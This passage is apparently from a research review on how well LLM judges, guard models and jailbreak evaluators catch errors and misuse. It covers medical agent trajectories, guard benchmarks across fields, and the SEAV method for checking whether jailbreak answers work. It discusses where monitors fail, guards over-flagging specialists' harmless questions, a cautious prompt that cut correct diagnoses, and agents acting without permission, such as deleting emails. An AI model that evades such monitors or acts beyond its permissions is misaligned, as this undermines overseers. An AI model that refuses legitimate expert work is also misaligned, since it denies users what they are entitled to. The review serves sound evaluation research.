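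Ghafouri ran two agents on 315 tasks and kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of fixed rules. She added some correct trajectories that she had scripted, for a total of 193 trajectories. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error from a set of eight types, and 60 copies with harmless edits, such as an extra zero after the decimal point. Six open-weight models judged every trajectory separately, without being told which were copies.

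The main measure is the difference between how often a judge flags the faulty trajectories and how often it flags their correct counterparts:

Δ = share of faulty trajectories flagged − share of correct counterparts flagged

This is essentially Youden's J for matched pairs, so a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 87.5%.

The judges' performance depended heavily on how much they could see. The results below are averages over the six judges, all instructed to look for errors step by step. Some errors changed the agent's final answer, while others, such as skipping a blood test, usually did not.

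| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The result in the first row was partly inevitable. If an agent orders potassium without checking the patient's level, but its final answer is the same as if it had checked, nobody can detect the error from that answer. The best a judge can do is say that it cannot tell. These judges instead flagged more than half of the correct trajectories, and 56% when given a more general instruction. They also could not detect errors that did change the final answer, because a false blood result looks as plausible as a true one to a reader without access to the record.

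Adding the system's responses raised Δ by 0.39 across all errors and cut false flags from 39% to 7%. With everything visible, including the agent's reasoning, Δ was 0.75 overall. Different instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it reduced Δ for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because a confident explanation makes a false number more believable.

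The judges' success also depended on the type of error. For each type, the next table shows the share that an average judge caught with everything visible and the share that the fixed rules caught.

| Planted error | Number | Caught by the average judge | Caught by the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action on the wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
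| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Order that contradicts a test result | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Required test never looked up | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 71% |

The 95% detection rate for tests that the agent never looked up overstates how well the judges recognised these errors. Δ was no higher than 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions of the same tasks. They seem to have been suspicious of those tasks in general.

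The fixed rules require no understanding of medicine, but they caught every skipped test and every dose error because Ghafouri had written the relevant requirements into them. They missed all the wrong codes, which no rule covered. The judges showed the opposite pattern in several rows. Flagging a trajectory if either the rules or a majority of the judges objected caught 97% of the errors. The benchmark's original grader, which had the correct answers, accepted all 38 trajectories with a skipped test.

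Adding judges helped much less than adding the rules. Six judges together reached a Δ of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. The gain was small because the judges mostly missed the same errors.

### Whether medical knowledge was the bottleneck

A lack of medical knowledge does not seem to be what held the judges back, because the error they found hardest to catch takes no medicine to recognise. It was a reported value that contradicts the record, such as when the record gives a blood sugar of 191 and the agent reports 119. Finding this mistake only requires comparing the two values, but the average judge missed half of these cases and a majority vote caught only 35%. The judges caught 93% of tenfold dose errors, which take at least a rough idea of the normal dose to recognise, unless the task supplies it.

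Some judges noticed the contradiction and still approved the trajectory. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that accompanied verdicts of "safe", and nine acknowledged that the reported value did not match the record. In those cases the judge had the knowledge and the evidence. It may have treated the mismatch as a clerical matter rather than a danger, or lost track of it while assessing whether the agent had completed its task. Chu and colleagues saw something similar in models that translated hateful texts until they were told to check the text first. In Ghafouri's experiment, however, a safety checklist that named clinical evidence and medication details produced much the same Δ as a general instruction, so better instructions may not be enough.

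Comparing two of the judges gives more direct evidence. MedGemma 27B is the medically trained counterpart of Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size.

| Judge | Δ | Faulty trajectories flagged | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% |
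| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78% | 3% |

MedGemma caught fewer errors than Gemma and raised the same proportion of false flags. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any. Nine cases are few, and one pair of models is not enough to establish a general rule, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in Δ runs from −0.14 to −0.02. Medical training may have made the model worse at following instructions or at comparing one part of a long text with another. Hashemzadeh and colleagues likewise found that Mistral-7B became no safer when they added medical and other specialist material.

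Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. The larger Qwen3 model's Δ was 0.14 higher than the smaller one's, and the larger gpt-oss model's was 0.08 higher. Comparing models by size doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning. The two best models had 27 and 32 billion parameters, and both did better than one with 120 billion. Even the smallest judge, with 8 billion, reached a balanced accuracy of about 83%.

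These results weaken the claim that a lack of domain knowledge is always what limits a judge. In these tasks the judges first lacked evidence, and they often failed to use it once they had it. But the experiment is a poor test of missing knowledge, because every judge had probably been trained on a lot of medical text and the tasks were short. The dose errors were also crude, and a judge that recognises ten times the usual dose of potassium may not recognise one and a half times the usual dose, or a weekly drug taken daily. In the finance questions, where the judges did lack the answer, a correct reference restored most of their accuracy. A plausible reading of both studies is that a lack of knowledge limits a judge until it has the deciding fact, after which more knowledge helps little.

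The study also included no clinicians. Ghafouri assigned the severity of each error by rule, and only 12 of the 416 fell into the most severe group. Most of the correct medication orders came from scripts, so they may be tidier than those a working agent would produce.

### Noticing what an answer leaves out

Judges do much worse when they have to notice an omission in ordinary medical advice. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can identify *incomplete* answers, meaning those with an omission that could lead a patient to an unsafe decision. For example, an answer might describe a drug's benefits accurately but fail to mention a dangerous interaction.

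The researchers used two collections. MedExpert has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and the mental health of young adults. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how much harm that could do, and by this standard 34% were incomplete. The second collection was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a medical dataset with marking criteria written by clinicians. These verdicts are less direct because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the clinicians' criteria, and it classed 77% as incomplete.

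DeLucia and colleagues measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen incomplete answer a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MedExpert the three judges scored between 0.49 and 0.56, whichever scoring method they used. On HealthBench the best result was 0.66, from GPT-5 Mini with a five-point scale for potential harm. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a hospital would have had to send 90% to 92% of all answers to a clinician, about as many as if it had picked them at random.

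Medical training again made no visible difference. OpenBioLLM, a model with additional biomedical training, scored between 0.49 and 0.59, no better than Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model of the same size. This comparison is less controlled than the one between MedGemma and Gemma, because OpenBioLLM and Llama 3.3 may differ in more than their medical training.

When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe. A judge like this could score well for reasons that have little to do with the clinician's concern. The judge's false flags mostly came from treating inessential gaps as serious. In about half to three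 quarters of its misses, it had not detected the gap.

Other researchers report the same weakness. Ghafouri reports that a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues tested judges on AI-written clinical notes and found that they could detect added or altered content but were near chance at detecting omissions. This matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. She also cites Gershon and colleagues, who found that judges agreed with physicians less on clinical reasoning and safety than on criteria they could check against the text.

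Ghafouri's judges, however, caught most of the tests that agents had skipped, and a skipped test is an omission too. Judges probably do better when the task clearly defines what should be there. An order for potassium obviously calls for a potassium level, and the judge can check the list of requests to see whether the agent looked one up. But a good answer about exercise in pregnancy could mention dozens of things, and a judge needs a clinician's sense of what tends to go wrong to know which of them a patient can't do without. General reading may not supply that.

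Specific checklists helped in Farrow and colleagues' study, but when DeLucia and colleagues tried checklists written by a language model on MedExpert, the judges stayed at chance. A checklist can't make up for missing knowledge if its author lacks the same knowledge. On HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the criteria, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues discount this result because the verdicts treated as correct came from GPT-4.1 applying those same criteria. The result shows that several models apply written criteria in roughly the same way, but not how closely a clinician would agree with them.

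Giving the judges worked examples made them flag more answers. On the three-point scale, the share of incomplete HealthBench answers that Llama caught rose from 4% to 47%. Llama's AUC on this scale rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat and regard the effect as a change of threshold, but Llama's gain may mean that the examples also taught this weaker judge something about what clinicians look for. The examples did not make any judge good enough to be useful.

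### High agreement and rare errors

Some studies of the same task report excellent results. *LLMs as medical safety judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with human annotators on eight aspects of safety. DeLucia and colleagues report that raw agreement in that study ranged from 68% to 99%. OpenBioLLM reached 89% agreement on missing content, but DeLucia and colleagues found it no better than chance at almost the same task.

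Differences in the share of incomplete answers could explain much of the contradiction. On the three-point scale that Diekmann and colleagues had also used, OpenBioLLM called nearly every answer complete and caught only 1% of the incomplete ones in either collection. A judge that called every answer complete would match the reference verdicts 89% of the time if 11% of answers were incomplete, but only 66% of the time in MedExpert and 23% in the HealthBench selection. So whether this explains the 89% depends on how many answers in the earlier study were incomplete. The objection does not apply to the judges in Ghafouri's experiment, because a judge gains nothing on Δ by passing everything.

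Rare errors cause a different problem for a strict judge. Ghafouri calculated that if only 1% of an agent's trajectories contained an error, three out of four warnings from the best judge would be false, even though it had flagged only a few percent of correct trajectories in the experiment. If 5% contained an error, 37% of its warnings would be false. In a hospital, the error rate would probably be closer to 1% with a good agent and to 5% with a mediocre one. Staff who see mostly false warnings may stop reading them.

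A study by a physician shows how far a strict judge can distort a measurement. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) examines *unsafe overconfidence*, which means giving a definite diagnosis or treatment when the information is insufficient or contradictory, without saying so or asking for more. Afrasyab gave four leading models 300 medical questions each, many with important details removed. The models answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that made them list the evidence they had and lacked before committing themselves. GPT-5.4 Nano, a very small model, then judged the answers.

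By this judge's ratings, the second prompt halved unsafe overconfidence, from 49.3% of answers to 24.7%. With a larger judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 5, the measured reduction was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. In almost all the cases where the two judges differed, the small one had flagged an answer that the larger one passed.

Three physicians then reviewed a selection of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them or what the judges had decided. The small judge had flagged every answer that a majority of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. If one answer in ten were unsafe, the judge would correctly flag 100 of 1,000 answers and wrongly flag 405, or about four safe answers for each unsafe one. Used as a first filter, it would halve the number of answers a human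 reviewer had to read and miss very few unsafe ones. However, using its flags to measure how often a model gives unsafe answers would produce a rate of about 50% instead of 10%.

The judge's error rates also changed from one set of answers to another. A judge that catches every unsafe answer and flags 45% of the safe ones would flag at least 45% of any set. This judge flagged only 24.7% of the answers to the second prompt, so its rate of false flags must have been much lower there than in the physicians' sample. That sample deliberately included many questions with missing information, which could explain some of the difference. The second prompt also made the models sound more cautious. If the judge responds to a cautious tone, it would flag fewer of these answers even if they were no safer, and part of the measured improvement could be a fall in false flags.

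Afrasyab tested one version of this worry, that a judge might reward answers just for using headings such as "evidence missing", which the new, cautious prompt required. He had the models use the same headings but told them to commit to a definite answer. On the questions used for this comparison, the judge flagged 79.8% of those answers, compared with 22.9% under the cautious prompt. The small judge was clearly responding to the answers' content rather than their layout. This is a point in its favour, although recognising whether an answer commits itself requires less medical knowledge than deciding whether the evidence justified the commitment.

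The overconfidence judge's criteria also counted any refusal to commit to a diagnosis as safe, even when the question contained everything needed to make one. The judge therefore could not detect the harm of withholding a correct diagnosis. On cases with complete information, the cautious prompt reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, as graded by a second model against the known answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy barely fell, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 58 percentage points.

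## Guard models tested on specialised misuse

A guard model that screens for misuse has to block a burglar's question and allow a locksmith's, although both may have the same correct answer. It can often do this without being able to tell whether the answer is true, but it needs enough of the field's vocabulary to identify what a request is about, and some information about what specialists normally ask.

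Most researchers report a guard's results as an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that flags every item can get a respectable F1. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of items that are harmful, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or 67 out of 100 when half the items are harmful.

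### Small guards with high scores

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters. Most guards write a verdict one token at a time, as a chatbot would. GLiGuard reads the text with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once, which makes it up to 17 times faster. On five collections of user requests, its F1 averaged 87.7. The best guard in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 89.4. Two larger guards scored lower than GLiGuard, averaging 82.5 (12 billion parameters) and 69.6 (27 billion).

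The researchers work for the company that makes GLiGuard, and they trained it on material from the same source as one of the five test collections. All five cover general harms, and one contains only unambiguously harmful requests. A guard can do well on these by recognising openly harmful requests, so the result does not show that a model with 0.3 billion parameters can recognise harm in chemistry.

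In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) divided the work among several small guards. They merged nine existing datasets into GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations covering 15 categories of harm. They then trained a specialist guard for each of five groups of categories, and a router that selects which specialists, if any, should check each conversation. The table compares the specialists with general guards trained on all the categories. Scores are F1, and the last column is the average of the five before it.

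| Guard | Agent safety | Cybersecurity | Physical harm | Non-violent misconduct | Social risks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 0.6B | 94.4 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 81.8 |
| Specialists, 4B | 94.9 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 82.3 |
| Specialists, 8B | 93.6 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 71.8 | 82.5 |
| General, 0.6B | 80.6 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| General, 4B | 81.6 | 81.4 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 79.5 |
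| General, 8B | 83.1 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 80.0 |

The smallest specialists beat the general guard of the same size in four of the five groups, and on average they beat even the 8-billion-parameter general guard. Specialists more than ten times larger scored less than a point higher. Mo and colleagues explain that different harms need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and that a single model blurs them.

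The largest gain was in agent safety, where the harm is often that an AI agent acts without permission, for example by deleting a user's emails. Recognising this takes a rule and hardly any specialist knowledge. In cybersecurity, which has a technical vocabulary, the smallest specialist guard gained only three points over the general guard of the same size.

Mo and colleagues calculate category scores only on unsafe conversations, so the table shows how well a guard names the type of harm, but not how often the cybersecurity specialist would flag an administrator's harmless question. The labels could also miss harms that only a specialist would notice. Three general-purpose language models agreed on the labels for 62% of the conversations, and human annotators settled the rest using written definitions. If all three models missed a harm, the conversation would be labelled safe.

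Training on GuardZoo also narrowed the gap between small and large general guards. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a widely used family of guards, told safe from unsafe conversations with 66.5% accuracy, and the 4-billion version with 77.0%. After training, they reached 87.4% and 89.2%. The test conversations were new, but they came from datasets the guards had trained on. On two datasets that the researchers had held back from training, the 4-billion version's F1 for unsafe conversations was 46, compared with 91 on the familiar datasets, and the 8-billion version's was 37. Part of the fall may be because harmful items were rarer in the held-back datasets. The researchers did not report results for the 0.6-billion version on these datasets, so it is unclear whether it would keep more of its gains there.

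Small guards can also improve a great deal without learning much about any field. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) further trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 public safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a request, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks whose formats were not in this training. On one of them, a collection of long agent logs, the guard nearly matched GPT-5.2. Its F1 on ordinary requests and answers fell by about a third of a point.

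A model cannot learn much chemistry or law from a thousand cases, so the original guard must already have been able to recognise most of these harms in a familiar format, but failed when the format was unfamiliar. In Xu's terms, the shortfall was mostly in utilisation.

### Results that favour larger guards

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards, including five families with models of more than one size. The guards read 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with four models' answers and reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Two of the four models had their refusals suppressed to ensure a supply of harmful text. The first row of the table is calculated from the share of items that were harmful, which was 57% for prompts, 46% for reasoning traces and 45% for answers.

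| Guard | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, reasoning | F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | – | 73 | 63 | 62 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.4 | 52.9 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| PolyGuard | 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
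| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 88.3 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

The larger model did better in every family, although the two YuFeng-XGuard models were practically equal on prompts. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma improved a lot with size, but even their larger versions scored at best slightly better than a guard that flags everything. In the other three families, size helped more with reasoning traces than with prompts. A reasoning trace can describe something harmful in the middle and end with a decision to refuse. Finding the harmful part takes careful reading, and the extra parameters probably helped with that.

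Performance often varied more between model families than between model sizes. The small YuFeng-XGuard model beat the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 by 22 points on prompts and 26 on reasoning traces. A developer who chooses a guard by size alone could therefore pick a weaker one.

None of this required much specialist knowledge. The risk categories are general, such as extremism and hate speech, and the labels came from a majority vote among the outputs of three language models. The harmful prompts came from a collection written to be harmful, while the harmless ones came from ordinary conversations with a chatbot. A guard could therefore do well on the prompts by recognising their topic, as in the test that mixes bad foraging advice with cake recipes.

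Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested how a guard's verdicts change when it understands less of the same material. Their 19 guards approve or block each action that an AI agent is about to take. For 1,220 labelled actions, they translated only the user's original request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic. They measured how often each guard changed its verdict after a trivial change in spacing, and subtracted that rate from the effect of translation.

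Every significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 percentage points, in a 9-billion-parameter guard when the request was in Amharic. Where results changed for guards with 12 billion or more, they mostly flagged more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. If the guards work like the made-up judge that knows the deciding fact for only some items, both groups knew it for fewer items, but the small guards tended to pass what they didn't understand and the larger ones tended to flag it.

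Translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of the verdicts given by guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. Some small guards also flagged more harmless actions, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the pattern "a tendency, not a threshold". The guards came from many developers, so size was not the only difference between them. The study applies to specialist misuse only by analogy, because a rare language resembles technical vocabulary that a guard has rarely seen.

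A guard can give stable verdicts without understanding the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard in the study, was unaffected by translation, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. It was evidently judging the action without using the request.

### Rules from finance, law and programming

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from the PolyGuard model in the previous table, tested guards within professional fields. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from regulators, professional bodies and companies, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They used language models with weak safeguards to write examples that broke each rule, then had each example rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic.

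The table gives recall followed by F1 for seven of the 19 guards in five of the eight fields. If half the items are harmful, as the pairing suggests, a guard that flags everything would have an F1 of 67.

| Guard | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 44.6 / 46.9 | 46.8 / 48.1 | 43.9 / 46.0 | 52.0 / 50.0 | 53.3 / 51.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 49.0 / 49.6 | 49.2 / 44.2 | 19.0 / 28.6 | 7.5 / 13.8 | 69.8 / 81.6 |
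| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 24.9 / 16.5 | 40.0 / 26.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 1.0 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 2.8 | 12.6 / 18.2 | 22.7 / 25.3 | 51.9 / 51.3 |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 86.0 / 90.4 | 74.3 / 80.2 | 84.4 / 80.0 | 54.6 / 63.8 | 90.0 / 85.0 |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 74.3 / 85.0 | 50.7 / 66.8 | 67.8 / 75.8 | 50.9 / 64.0 | 89.5 / 87.7 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 75.6 / 85.9 | 55.7 / 71.0 | 51.7 / 62.9 | 33.1 / 49.0 | 90.2 / 83.9 |

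Kang and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not always better, and the Granite models support this. The smaller Granite model had higher recall in all five fields and a much higher F1 in law. The smallest Llama Guard is poor evidence for small guards, although it caught far more harmful code than the larger one. Its recall and F1 were close to 50 in every field, which is what random guessing would score on a balanced test.

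A guard can score low even when it understands the field. GPT-4o surely has more legal knowledge than a model with 3 billion parameters, yet it caught fewer of the legal violations. ShieldGemma caught almost nothing in finance and law at either size, and a commercial filter from Microsoft had a recall of 0% in finance and 0.3% in law. These guards probably scored low because their developers trained them to look for harms such as hate speech and violence, not insider trading or forged court filings. Such a guard may understand a request and still allow it because it is applying a different policy.

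The guards generally made more misses than false flags. One exception was Llama Guard 2 in law, where it had the highest recall, 86.6%, but an F1 of only 62.2, so it must have flagged many harmless legal requests too.

The harmless examples cover the same topics as the harmful ones, so a guard has to detect the user's intent rather than just the topic to do well. For example, one request might be about how to hide a conflict of interest from a client, and the paired request about how to disclose one. Most adults could tell which request is harmful without legal training. Poly-Guard therefore mostly tests whether a guard can recognise a bad purpose in a professional setting.

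Code is probably the main exception. Some of its rules concern insecure programming patterns, and recognising these takes some knowledge of programming. Code was also the hardest field. No guard caught more than 56.1% of its harmful items, while the best recall in every other field was at least 79%. The highest F1 on code was 64, below the score for flagging everything. This fits the view that guards do worse when the harm depends on technical knowledge. But GPT-4o could write competent code and still caught only a third of the violations, so other causes, such as what guards learn to look for, must matter too.

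### Training data or capacity

If a small guard misses something, its developer can make it larger or train it on better examples. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue for better examples. Their benchmark has 2,653 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each task has a harmful aim, but its individual steps look like ordinary software work. Four guards read descriptions of the steps without seeing an agent carry them out.

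When given the full list of steps, the three Qwen3Guard models flagged 16.6% (0.6 billion parameters), 15.3% (4 billion) and 16.2% (8 billion) of the tasks. Llama Guard 3, which also has 8 billion parameters, flagged 27.0%. No guard flagged more than 5% when shown only the first step. Feng and colleagues conclude from the nearly equal Qwen3Guard results that the guards are limited by their training data rather than their capacity.

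The results show that making this family of guards larger, without changing how its developers train it, does not help with these tasks. They are weaker evidence that better training would help, because the researchers did not try it. All three models failed on more than four fifths of the tasks, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference between them. It also had no harmless tasks, so Llama Guard's higher figure could come from better recognition or from a greater readiness to flag anything. For some tasks, the description may not contain enough information to tell harmful work from ordinary maintenance, in which case neither more training data nor a larger model would help.

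The retraining experiments support Feng and colleagues more directly. Mo and colleagues brought a 0.6-billion-parameter guard to within two points of a guard seven times its size, and Pham and colleagues raised the score of another 0.6-billion-parameter guard by 45 points by retraining it on a thousand cases. In TRACE, however, the largest Qwen3Guard beat the smallest by four points on reasoning traces, so size has some effect even in this family.

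Training data can teach a guard model habits or facts. A small model can probably learn a habit, such as considering all the steps of a task together, as well as a large one can. Pham and colleagues' result concerns habits. But a guard cannot learn which substance a technical name refers to from examples about another substance, so teaching it the facts of a whole field means putting much of the field into the training set. If guards fail on chemistry because they lack facts, then a shortage of training data is a shortage of domain knowledge, and Feng and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the coupling argument. A small guard might hold the facts it needs for one field, but perhaps not for all of them.

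### Harmless questions from specialists

A guard model also has to allow legitimate questions from chemists, toxicologists and security researchers, and these benchmarks measure that badly. AgentHazard and SoSBENCH contain only harmful requests. The harmless prompts in TRACE are ordinary conversations. Poly-Guard includes harmless items matched to its harmful ones, some of them on cybersecurity, but language models wrote them, and the benchmark does not cover chemistry, biology or medicine. A test would be more informative if it combined real questions from people who work in a field with harmful requests on the same subjects, all labelled by specialists.

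Without such a test, a low overall rate of false flags can hide a serious problem for a small group of users. Suppose that 200 of a university's 10,000 harmless requests come from chemists, and that a guard flags 60% of the chemists' requests and 1% of everyone else's. It would wrongly flag 120 requests from chemists and 98 from other users. The overall rate of 2.2% would look low to the developer, even though the chemists would find the service close to useless.

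The larger PolyGuard model had one of the best results on prompts in TRACE, missing 9.6% of the harmful ones and flagging 9.1% of the harmless ones. As with Ghafouri's judges, most of its flags would still be wrong if harmful requests were rare. If 1% of requests were harmful, about ten in eleven flags would be wrong. The share of these wrong flags that fell on specialists would depend on how much the guard relied on the topic, and a guard that cannot judge purpose or detail has little else to rely on.

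### Whether a harmful answer would work

An answer can look dangerous but be useless, for example because it gives the right steps in an order that cannot work. This matters little for guard models, which can block the answer anyway. But researchers usually measure how dangerous a model is by how often it gives harmful answers to jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safeguards), and they overstate the danger if they count answers that would fail.

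In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a scoring method designed to discount empty or unhelpful answers of this kind. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, go further and ask whether the answer is correct. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer meets four criteria:

- it addresses the harmful request
- its claims are factually correct
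- its steps come in an order that can be carried out
- it is complete enough to be of practical use

The SEAV evaluator divides an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It then shuffles the steps, so that their original order does not influence the result, and has a language model work out which ones must come before others. Finally, a model reads all the findings and scores how usable the answer is.

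The researchers tested SEAV on 154 answers in which a model appeared to comply with a harmful request but deliberately included errors. They also tested it on 262 ordinary answers that people had labelled as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks. All the evaluators in the table used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Evaluator | Deliberately wrong answers accepted as successful | Agreement with human labels on the ordinary answers |
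|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| A single judge with web search | 57.1% | 86.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| JADES, which scores parts of an answer separately | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 91.6% |

SEAV accepted the fewest wrong answers, but still more than four in ten. Some of those may have been correct, because the researchers assumed an answer was wrong if the model had chosen to mislead, and did not check each one. StrongREJECT agreed best with the human labels but accepted nearly every deliberately wrong answer. Agreement with those labels is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

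Giving the single judge a search engine made almost no difference, although the facts it needed may well have been online. SEAV also used search but checked each step separately, which probably explains much of its advantage. As with Xu's monitors, access to a fact was not enough without a procedure for using it. The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers ran SEAV with GLM-5 and a different search service, it accepted only 18.2% of the wrong answers.

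The ordering check was tested on 137 harmless how-to guides. When the steps were rearranged so that a guide could no longer work, SEAV withdrew its approval from 61% of the guides it had accepted, and StrongREJECT from 1.5%. The single judge with web search withdrew its approval from 82%, but it had accepted only 60 of the original guides, compared with 136 for SEAV.

When SEAV evaluated answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks, it rejected 51% of the sample from one benchmark, 35% and 22% from two others, and none from the fourth. Each sample contained between 49 and 77 answers, and nobody independently checked the cases where SEAV disagreed with the original label. SEAV accepted many wrong answers in the other test, so some of the jailbreaks it confirmed may be useless too. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues also found that SEAV can accept instructions too vague to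 follow, such as "tighten until secure".

Deciding whether an answer would work is the same task as judging advice, so it also requires facts about the field. SEAV gets those facts from the web, using about eight model calls and five searches per answer. Checking a thousand answers one after another costs around $200 and takes nine hours. At about half a minute per answer, this is too slow for a guard that users have to wait for.

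A guard model can usually judge a request by its subject and the user's purpose, without knowing whether the answer is correct. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues accept that a model should refuse whether or not its answer would have been correct. But a developer who wants to know how much real help a model gives a wrongdoer needs an evaluator that knows the field or can look it up.

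## Small aligned models steering larger ones

A small guide that steers a larger model as it writes appeals to developers because only the guide needs extra safety training, which saves most of the cost. But gaps in the guide's knowledge affect the answer. A guide that hasn't learned how often arthritis patients take methotrexate may turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a judge with the same gap may let a wrong answer through.

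### How a guide changes the next word

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (the examples below treat a token as a word). A guide can act at every step:

1. Both models read the request and the answer so far.
2. Each model gives every possible next word a probability.
3. The software combines the two sets of probabilities and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.
4. The software picks a word from the combined probabilities, adds it to the answer and starts again.

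The two models need the same vocabulary, because otherwise the software could not match up their words in step 3. Let *L*(*x*) be the probability that the large model gives to a word *x*, and *G*(*x*) the probability that the guide gives to it. One way to combine them is a weighted geometric mix:

new probability of *x* ∝ *L*(*x*)^(1 − *w*) × *G*(*x*)^*w*

The formula uses ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the software still has to rescale the result. The weight *w* runs from 0, where the guide has no influence, to 1, where the guide alone determines the result.

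Another way uses two versions of the small model, one with safety training (*A*) and one without (*U*):

new probability of *x* ∝ *L*(*x*) × [*A*(*x*) / *U*(*x*)]^*α*

Here the large model's probability rises for words that safety training made more likely in the small model and falls for words that the training made less likely. The exponent *α* sets how large these changes are.

The numbers in this example are invented. The large model has written "10 mg by mouth," and gives "weekly" a probability of 0.9 and "daily" 0.1. The guide has no information about methotrexate and gives each word 0.5. In an equal geometric mix (*w* = ½), "weekly" gets √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 and "daily" gets √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22. After rescaling, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The probability of "daily," the dangerous word, has therefore risen from 0.1 to 0.25, although the guide gave both words the same probability.

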